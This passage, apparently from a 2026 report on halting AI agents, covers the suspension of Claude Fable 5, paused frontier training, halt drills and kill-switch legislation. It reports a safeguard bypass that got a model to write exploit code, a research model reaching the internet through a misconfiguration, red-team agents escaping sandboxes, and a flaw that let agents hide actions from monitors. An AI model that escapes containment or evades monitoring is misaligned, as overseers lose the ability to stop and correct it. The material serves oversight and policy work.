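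According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. The directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone but kept its other models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

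The directive is unpublished, so the government's reasons are known mostly second-hand. According to Mondaq, the government feared that hackers could use Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in other systems and cause significant harm. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit.

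Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had led to no known harm, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already public. It later reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that if a bypass this narrow justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

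If the comparison with weaker models is accurate, withdrawing Fable 5 over this particular technique would not have stopped an attacker who could use GPT-5.5 instead. But the comparison comes from Anthropic, which wanted its model back, and it doesn't rule out that a better version of the technique would have unlocked more. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. The government could reasonably have halted first and investigated afterwards. Its letter is harder to justify because, according to Anthropic, it gave no specific details of the concern, and a developer can't fix a fault that nobody has described.

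Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

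The models came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. These stages limited who could use the models, unlike the refund agent's stages, which limit how much it can pay. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, could presumably return first because its users were few and known. Perez notes that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of reopening, in stages and conditional on evidence.

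Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging such bypasses, which could also help set conditions for a future halt. It scores how much capability a bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If the company and the government agreed on a scale, they might still disagree about a bypass, but they would be using the same measurements.

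An agent running on Fable 5 that kept retrying its requests would have started again when the model returned on July 1, without anyone deciding to restart it, and worked through tasks almost three weeks old. For a coding agent, Opus 4.8 might also have handled requests that Fable 5 used to answer. A business should put its own halt on an agent when a supplier withdraws the model, so that the model's return doesn't restart the agent. Mondaq also advises planning a switch to another provider or to manual work.

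### Resuming paused training

Later that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide when it was safe to resume work they had paused themselves. The pauses stopped model training and testing at the companies and their testing partners, but did not halt deployed agents working for customers.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held its largest planned run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller runs on September 1.

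Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks, it also paused training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks. By August 31 most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

| Condition for resuming | OpenAI | Anthropic |
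|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A single breach must not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks | Stronger isolation for high-risk tests, and no internet access by default |
| Monitoring | Covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for models at or above a set capability | A classifier blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person |
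| The model's behaviour | Stronger evidence from smaller runs before the largest one | Still under investigation when most training resumed |
| Outside testers | Not among its stated conditions | Must commit to rules on isolation, scope and monitoring |

OpenAI asked for more evidence about the model itself, while Anthropic relied more on containing its model. Anthropic's approach allows an earlier return, but its classifier then has to catch whatever the training hasn't corrected. Neither company published a figure, such as a maximum rate of attempted escapes, that would let outsiders check whether it had met its conditions.

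OpenAI's conditions soon proved insufficient. In September, less than four weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services.

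OpenAI made repairs, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on October 1, eleven days after the pause began. It also reported that its agents had found no trivial way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. Attacking the repaired system before resuming training provides better evidence than a list of new safeguards, because it can reveal that the safeguards don't work.

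### Who should judge the evidence

In each of these pauses, the developer decided when it had met its own conditions. Nolan (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) both attribute the details of Anthropic's pause to the company's own post.

Developers know their systems best, but they also bear the cost of every day of a pause. OpenAI acknowledges that its new security standards have added great cost and delay to its research. Developers can also make honest mistakes. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and readmitted flagged environments only after fixing them. Even so, its reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use. In a later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of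 misalignment this severe.

Outside evaluators can find faults that a developer has missed, but they can't say whether it is safe to resume until they have tested the repairs. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

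A government can test the repair and withhold permission, as the United States did with Fable 5. But the Commerce Department both issued the directive and runs CAISI, which tested the new safeguards. A department that halted a model may be reluctant to admit it overreacted, or may face political pressure to let the model return.

The shop's rule for clearing a halt would also work for a halted agent. The developer would present the evidence, an evaluator with no stake in the restart would test the repair, and the agent would resume work only if both agreed. The evaluator would need access to the logs and the system, and Perez wants the law to guarantee that access.

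The main objection to requiring an outsider's permission to restart an agent is that a company may then hesitate to pause it. This is a serious drawback, because voluntary pauses are useful precisely when nobody else knows enough to order one. I would require outside consent only when a system has already acted beyond its authority, and let companies end precautionary pauses themselves. The outside evaluator should give a decision with reasons by a set deadline. If it misses the deadline, a second evaluator should take over, and the work should stay paused until one of them has tested the repair.

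## Testing that a halt works

The shop can safely restart the refund agent only if it can halt it again. Customers complain within the hour if an engineer breaks the refund system, but staff rarely use the halt, so the shop may not find out that it is broken until an emergency. MuleSoft advises customers to practise halting and restoring a test agent before they first have to halt one for real.

### An acceptance test

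A buyer can run the following tests before accepting a halt, and an auditor can run them on one already in use. The tests need a copy of the whole system, including the gateway, the halt database and the clearing service, with a payment account that holds no real money. The queue should stay full throughout, so that if no refunds are issued, a lack of work can't be the reason.

| Test | Action | Expected result | Sign of failure |
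|---|---|---|---|
| Halt under load | Press the wall button while all three workers are issuing refunds | The gateway refuses every refund it checks once the halt is in the database | The gateway approves a later refund |
| Restart of every worker | Kill all three workers during a halt and let them restart | The gateway keeps refusing | A refund goes through |
| New deployment | During a halt, install a new version with a new identity and a fourth worker | The gateway refuses the new version too | The new version pays a customer |
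| Restored backup | Restore the halt database from a copy made before the halt, and restart the gateway | Every agent stays halted until staff have checked the records | The agent returns to "running" |
| Unreachable halt store | Disconnect the gateway from the halt database, once during a halt and once while the agent is running | The gateway refuses all refunds both times | A refund goes through after any cached answer has expired |
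| Clear without credentials | Send a clear command straight to the clearing service, bypassing the dashboard's login | The service refuses and logs the attempt | The halt ends, or the log has no entry |
| Clear with the agent's own credentials | Send the command with the refund agent's token, then with the claims checker's | The service refuses and logs which agent's token it received | The halt ends, or the log is missing an attempt or names the wrong agent |
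| Replayed clear | Copy two signed approvals, have the clearers cancel them, then send the copies while the halt is active | The service refuses and logs the attempt | The halt ends |
| One of two halts cleared | Impose two halts, clear one properly and press "resume" | The agent stays halted | The agent starts paying refunds |

The tester should count payments in the payment service's own records instead of relying on the dashboard.

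A refusal to clear a halt is informative only if a valid request would have succeeded. If the clearing service has crashed, nobody can clear a halt, even with the right credentials, and a careless tester might count that as a pass. Each test of an unauthorized request should therefore end with a valid one, signed by two people, and that request must succeed.

In the replay test, the halt must still be active when the copies of the approval arrive. Once the halt has ended, a resent approval has nothing to clear, so it has no effect even in a system without replay protection.

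Buyers can also test a vendor's claims. MuleSoft claims that when an agent is quarantined, its automated retries stop working and neighbouring agents reject its requests. To check this, a buyer could start a script of retries, quarantine the agent and then have the agent ask a neighbouring agent for help.

MuleSoft also advertises a tamper-evident log in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. The buyer can alter an entry and see whether the software detects it. The buyer should also delete the last few entries, which is harder to detect because the remaining chain is still consistent. The deletion shows only if somebody saved the latest hash elsewhere before the deletion.

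### Measuring a halt

Four measures show how well a halt worked. The shop should set its limits before a drill, when nobody has a result to defend.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Limit for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time from trigger to last action | Time of the last action that took effect, minus the time somebody pressed the button | 2 seconds |
| Actions completed after the trigger | Number and value of actions that took effect after the press | 3 actions, worth $600 |
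| Share of sub-agents reached | Sub-agents whose next action an enforcement point refused, divided by all those running at the trigger | 100% |
| Refused clears logged | Refused clears in the log, compared with the number the tester attempted | All of them |

The first two limits match, because three workers at full speed issue three refunds in two seconds.

The tester should first compare the clocks of the button and the payment service, since a half-second difference is a quarter of the time limit.

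The number of running sub-agents has to come from outside the halt's own software, for example from the cloud platform's list of running programs. If the halt's software has no record of a sub-agent, it will neither stop it nor count it, so it will still report that 100% of sub-agents were stopped.

### A drill on the refund agent

Suppose the shop runs a drill on its test copy. The refund agent has two sub-agents, the courier agent and the claims checker, which has its own permission to issue store credit. The tester combines the logs of all the services involved:

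| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | Wall button | The tester triggers halt D-17 |
| 10:00:00.3 | Gateway | Worker 2's $35 refund passes the check |
| 10:00:00.4 | Halt database | D-17 comes into force |
| 10:00:00.6 | Payment service | Worker 2's $35 refund goes out |
| 10:00:00.9 to 10:00:02.0 | Gateway | Refuses the next refund from each worker, citing D-17 |
| 10:00:02.1 | Gateway | Refuses the courier agent, citing D-17 |
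| 10:00:07.8 | Store-credit service | The claims checker issues $50 in credit for the refund agent |
| 10:05:00 | Clearing service | Refuses a clear without credentials |
| 10:06:00 | Clearing service | Refuses a clear with the refund agent's token |

At 10:07, the tester also tried to clear the halt with the claims checker's token. D-17 stayed active, but the attempt does not appear in the log.

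Anyone who checked only the refunds would conclude that this halt worked. One refund went out 0.6 seconds after the trigger, but it had passed the gateway's check before the halt took effect.

However, the shop also loses money when the claims checker issues store credit. With store credit counted, the last action came 7.8 seconds after the trigger, almost four times the limit. Two actions worth $85 took effect, which is within the limit. The halt reached one of the two sub-agents, and the log contains two of the three refused clears. The drill therefore fails on three of the four measures.

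Even the 7.8-second figure is too favourable, because the claims checker stopped when it ran out of customers to compensate, not because of the halt. It had only one customer. If the refund agent had given it 200, the checker could have issued $10,000 in credit.

The shop should route store credit through the gateway and make the clearing service log every refusal. The shop should then repeat the whole acceptance test, because changing the gateway may have broken something else.

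### How much clean drills prove

Suppose the shop makes these repairs and then runs 60 drills without a failure. As with the clean refunds in the staged return, the chance of *n* independent clean drills in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the halt's failure rate. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than this, *n* tests would all succeed less than 5% of the time.

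The last column below shows what the bound would mean for a shop that halts its agent once a month.

| Clean drills | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that at least one of 12 halts fails, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 86% |
| 60 | 5% | 46% |
| 300 | 1% | 11% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but 60 clean drills aren't enough to show that. Running more takes little effort if software runs them. At two minutes each, 300 drills take ten hours.

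Running one script 300 times does not give 300 independent trials. If the halt fails only while a worker is renewing its token, a script that always triggers the halt just after a renewal will never expose the fault. The tests should vary the time, the load, the number of workers and the person or program that triggers the halt.

The formula is useful for faults that occur by chance, such as a lost message, but it is little help with a fault that is either present or absent, such as a missing login check. Sending the same unauthenticated clear request 300 times is hardly better than sending it once. The tester would learn more by trying 20 different ways of reaching the clearing service.

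Testers also have to count their failures. One failure in 60 drills raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 5% to about 7.7%. If testers dismiss that drill as a mishap and report 59 successful ones, they will claim a bound of about 5%. Repairing a fault changes the system, so they should then restart the count from zero. The same applies, at least in part, to every new release.

### Why a drill may not carry over to live use

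A halt that works in every drill on the test copy may still fail on the live system, because the two are rarely identical. The live system may have a worker that the test copy lacks, and it accumulates scheduled jobs, old tokens and shortcuts that nobody copied. For example, an engineer may have given one worker the payment credential directly and forgotten to remove it. That worker could bypass the gateway, and a drill on a copy without the credential would not reveal this.

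The model may also behave differently if something in its context suggests a test. This matters little when testing the gateway's refusals, which don't depend on the model, but it matters when testing whether the agent can clear its own halt. If the agent never tries, the test doesn't show that an attempt would fail. The tester should therefore use the agent's credentials and tools to try every way of clearing the halt themselves.

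Staff also behave differently in a drill. If they know it starts at ten o'clock, they are already watching the screen. In an emergency, they might take four minutes to notice the fault, which could cost $72,000, while a halt that then takes two seconds costs at most another $600. The shop should therefore also measure the time from the first bad refund to the trigger, and once staff have practised, some drills should come without warning.

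*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on the governance blog Bureau of AI, recommends a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency, followed by a live drill where feasible. It advises recording who can disable the system, how long that takes and what else stops working. A tabletop exercise may reveal that the only person with the right key is away, but it won't find a worker process that has its own payment credential and could keep spending after the halt.

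The shop can afford live drills on the refund agent. Halting it for five minutes at full demand delays 450 refunds and costs about $450, so monthly drills cost about $5,400 a year. The shop should run some tests only on the copy, especially restoring an old backup, which could destroy real records if done on the live system. The vaccine warehouse should hold its live drills when staff are on site to take over the cooling.

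### Who should test

The engineers who built the halt should test it at every release, since they know the system and can automate the tests. But an engineer who forgot to make the halt cover store credit will probably forget to test for it too. Staff from another department could run the drills, although they may hesitate to fail a colleague's work just before a launch.

In principle, an outside tester has neither problem. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18, calls for recommendations, developed with national experts, on whether to require a kill switch for frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The experts were to consider having an independent organization verify "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works. Repeated checks make sense because a certificate for one version of the software is weak evidence about later versions.

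California's recommendations, published in November, would require AI companies to develop verified shutdown protocols for their models, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that independent technical bodies would periodically test the procedures to check that a model can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations are not binding.

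Outside testing costs money, takes up engineers' time and can delay releases. It also gives outsiders detailed knowledge of the halt's weaknesses, which would be useful to a thief.

Whether an outside test is worth buying for the refund shop depends on what the shop's own drills leave out. Suppose the test costs $50,000 a year, the shop halts its agent 12 times a year, and one halt in ten responds to a real fault. If each failure to stop a real fault costs $1.08 million, the test must reduce the failure rate by about 3.9 percentage points to pay for itself. After 300 clean drills, the shop's failure rate is probably below 1%, so the test can't reduce it that much unless it finds a failure the drills never covered, such as one involving the store credit.

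When a halt fails on a frontier model, people other than its developer may suffer most of the harm. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face. A developer that weighs the cost of testing only against its own losses will test too little, which is the best argument for requiring tests by law.

A legal requirement can still become a formality if the company chooses the tester, the date and the system, because it can prepare one clean installation and pass every year. The L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) says that California's plan aims for accurate risk assessments instead of "regulatory theater". Auditors also want repeat business. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch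 to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under the recommendations, the state could revoke the licences of auditors who lack independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies, and assigning them would do more to remove the pressure.

OpenAI's new programme shows how hard it is to give outsiders enough access. In November the company announced that staff from four organizations would work as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen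 the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Conversations with staff are especially valuable for testing a halt. An engineer might mention having given a worker agent its own payment credential, which won't be in the official documents. Bureau of AI warns that a reviewer who sees only what the company selects is external but not independent.

The four assessments also don't seem to test whether OpenAI can stop an agent and keep it stopped. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they cover whether models covertly work against their developers, whether safeguards would detect this, and how well OpenAI monitors and evaluates its models' alignment. In September, OpenAI had agents attack their restricted environments, but that exercise tested containment rather than halting.

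MuleSoft recommends that its customers run drills, but its kill switch announcement includes no results from drills of its own. Buyers should ask every vendor how many drills it has run, under what conditions, and what failed. They should treat a claim that a halt works as untested if it comes without these details.

An audit is less likely to be a formality if the auditor gives no notice of the date, tests the live system as well as the copy, and publishes the failures. The company or regulator can check whether the auditor tests the halt properly by planting a harmless fault beforehand, such as a fourth worker that reaches the test payment account without going through the gateway, and seeing whether the auditor still passes the system.

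## What laws and bills require of a halt

An auditor can check whether the shop's halt works, but only a law can require the shop to have one. Four questions help to judge such a law: who may trigger a halt, who may clear it, whether it must last until somebody clears it, and whether the system may override it. As of December 2026, legislators have mostly addressed the first question.

| Instrument | Status | Who may trigger | Who may clear | Must the halt last? | May the system override it? |
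|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but the stop duty starts in December 2027 | The people overseeing the system, and the business using it | Left open | Left open | No, according to a recital |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | The provider, at a ministry's request | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | In force | The developer or provider, or the authorities | Left open | Left open | Left open |
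| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | The US Homeland Security secretary | The secretary or a court, on appeal | The order has no end date | An attempt is grounds for an order |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in the Senate | The developer | Left open | Left open | No, in its sponsor's account |
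| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | The organization whose network the agent uses | Left to future standards | Left to future standards | No, in its sponsors' account |
| California's September 2026 order | Signed, but it only asks for recommendations | The state, if legislators adopt the recommendations | Left open | Left open | Testers would check |

### The laws in force

The EU AI Act requires a way to stop the system only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14(4)(e), the supplier has to build the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. This applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier can argue for a weaker control where little is at stake.

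Under Article 26(5), a business that uses the system must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that normal use may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. This low threshold suits a halt, which staff should trigger long before they are sure. But neither article specifies who may end the suspension, on what evidence, or whether the system must stay off when its server restarts.

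Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers constraints that a system cannot override, explains the law's purpose but creates no duty. However, a stop that an agent could release would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because people can't effectively interrupt a system that can restart itself. Builders should therefore treat the recital as if it were binding.

Under Article 14(5), when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, the user generally may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The legislators did not set the same requirement for restarting a halted system.

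None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's July 2026 report on the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, the high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The refund agent probably falls into neither group. If the shop used the same software to choose which applicants to interview, the stop duty would apply from December 2, 2027.

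Perez notes that Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which predates the current generation of agents, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. The act describes this as an urgent stop from outside. The head of a ministry may request one to prevent urgent danger to someone's life or body, and the provider must comply unless it has a good reason not to. The provider therefore has to decide quickly whether its reason is good enough.

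Under Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, the developer or provider must act urgently to fix, suspend or withdraw a system when a serious incident occurs. It must also notify the authorities, who may require a suspension themselves. The first decision therefore rests with the companies, which can carry it out fastest. Like the Korean act, the article covers stopping a system but gives little guidance on when to restart it.

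### California's vetoed bill

California nearly imposed a broader duty in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill would have covered models that took enormous computing power and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to state in writing when it would do so.

The bill's definition of a full shutdown covered the training of the model, the model itself and all modified versions, but only those under the developer's control. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, other people's copies could keep running. The bill also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models.

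SB 1047 did not say who could restart a model. Presumably the developer could decide when to do so, subject to the bill's other safety duties and the risk of a lawsuit from the state's attorney general. Newsom objected that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

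H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026, is the most detailed of the American proposals. The draft that Lieu's office published, US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers a system if its training used computing power worth more than $100 million, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The refund shop would not qualify, but the company that supplies its model might.

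A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. All four act on the model or on access to it, so none would stop a refund script already running on a shop's own server.

The Homeland Security secretary, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a company to use these powers after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from conduct that nobody intended. They also include a system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if no one is hurt.

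After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check this by audit or inspection. These requirements are sound because they protect the evidence and don't rely solely on the company's own dashboard to establish whether the halt worked.

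The bill is much weaker on ending a halt. Suppose an order arrives at noon on March 1:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Noon on March 3 | The company may ask the secretary to reconsider |
| Five days after the request, so March 8 at the latest | The secretary decides, and silence counts as a refusal |
| April 30 | The company may ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order |

The order stays in force while the secretary considers the request, which is sensible because a halt that ended whenever somebody appealed would be useless. But 48 hours is rarely long enough to repair a model. Fable 5 returned 19 days after the government's directive, once Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Under H.R. 9917, the period for asking the secretary to reconsider would have closed before the repair was finished, and a court would mainly consider whether the order was lawful when the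 secretary made it. The secretary could presumably withdraw an order after a repair, but the bill doesn't require this or specify what evidence the company should bring.

Under the bill, the secretary may order a company to shut down a model that sabotages its own shutdown. The company then needs a second shutdown method that the model can't reach, but the bill doesn't require one. The department could require one in its rules, though the bill doesn't instruct it to. The bill also doesn't explain how a company should verify that an order is genuine. An extortionist might forge an order to take a widely used model offline, so the company and the department should agree in advance on signatures and a number to call back.

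The maximum penalty for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day. A company with $500 million in annual revenue from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so defying the order would be ruinous. A company with $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day and could pay the fine and keep most of its revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is probably a more serious threat to the larger company than the fine.

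### The break-in the bill might have missed

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents were in a test and used a model the company had not released.

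A lawyer could dispute the first point, because the draft defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents that have reached another company's servers have left that environment. The second point is harder to answer. The simplest fix would be to drop the testing exception whenever a system affects anyone outside the test, and to cover unreleased models from companies that already qualify.

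In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins in January. Otherwise the bill lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it, though Lieu will by then be in the leadership of a Democratic House.

### Bills that leave the switch with companies

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants developers to have a kill switch but would let them decide when to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether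 doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported before the objection that senators expected none of the chamber's AI bills to advance.

A bill can easily address Paul's worry about scope by setting thresholds, as H.R. 9917 does. But thresholds only spare the hospital from having to build a switch. If its prescription software runs on a large company's model, the hospital loses the software when that company stops the model. H.R. 9917 deals with this a little better, since the department must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and can have companies move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

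The Stop Rogue AI Act is the proposal most relevant to an ordinary business like the shop. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would direct NIST to write standards for organizations that have agents on their networks. The standards would explain how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them, and revoke an agent's access at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The shop would need the inventory as much as the power to revoke, because it can't halt an agent it doesn't know about.

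Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. For everyone else, the standards would be guidance. The sponsors want people to have "the final say" over an agent's access. A good standard could turn that into a rule that no machine may clear a halt, but the standard might require only a revoke button, which would let the agent request a new token a minute later.

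It is unclear whether the bill has been formally introduced. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the bill was expected to be introduced on September 3, and Gottheimer's office announced it on September 9. A week later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among bills that lawmakers had announced but not formally introduced.

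### Proposals for other emergency powers

Two further proposals in Congress would let the federal government act before an incident. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on November 19, would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

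Acting early is the better policy when the harm could be irreversible, but it makes the evidence harder to judge, because an official has to assess a prediction instead of counting ten deaths. Bureau of AI objects that neither the SAFE AI Act's outline nor California's recommendations specify what evidence would establish an imminent risk.

California's recommendations came out of Newsom's September order, which did not itself require any company to install a halt. The recommendations include powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. The governor-elect has promised to take them up with the legislature from January, according to Bureau of AI. The state would then need a rule for returning a model to service, which it could take from the conditions companies have already set for their own pauses.

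A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports. The pause would apply to an industry rather than a running agent, but unlike most of the other proposals, the bill states a condition for ending it. Companies would then need approval before deploying an advanced system. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

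### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully specified how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume.

The United States had no federal regime for stopping AI when Perez wrote in October. State AI laws required companies to report, assess or disclose, but gave nobody the power to interrupt a running system. President Trump signed an executive order in June that recognized the risks of agents but did not specify who may order a deployment halted.

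The count of forty instruments doesn't measure how well each one works. A single binding law that covers a large market may matter more than twenty sets of guidelines, and general powers that don't mention AI can still be used to stop an AI system, as happened with the export-control directive on Fable 5. But the survey shows that a builder would have to wait a long time for a regulator to define a sound halt.

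### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied how often people stop an AI system that does harm. He collected about 1,400 incidents and had two language models from different companies code each one independently, under rules he had fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 incidents in the analysis and found no stop in roughly 80% of them.

Where somebody could have stopped the system but did not, the coding recorded what was missing. For informational, economic and social harms, the gap was mostly legal or institutional, such as a lack of authority to order a stop. For physical harms and for agents, what was missing was mostly the technical means to stop the system.

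A law that only lets an official order a halt would do little if the agents' operators can't carry it out. On this evidence, the duty in H.R. 9917 to maintain a shutdown capability is at least as important as the secretary's emergency power.

Fixing the coding rules in advance made it harder to adjust them to suit a conclusion, and using models from two companies gave some protection against the quirks of either. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not prove they were right. They could also classify incidents only from what somebody had written, so an incident whose report omitted a shutdown would look the same as one in which nobody stopped the system.

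The 80% figure also doesn't mean that people fail to stop four in five dangerous systems. An agent that staff halted before it caused harm would be missing from a collection of harmful incidents. Some harms, such as a single false statement, are over before anybody could intervene. The study is better evidence of what was lacking when nobody stopped a system than of how often stops succeed.

### Whether a government should hold the switch

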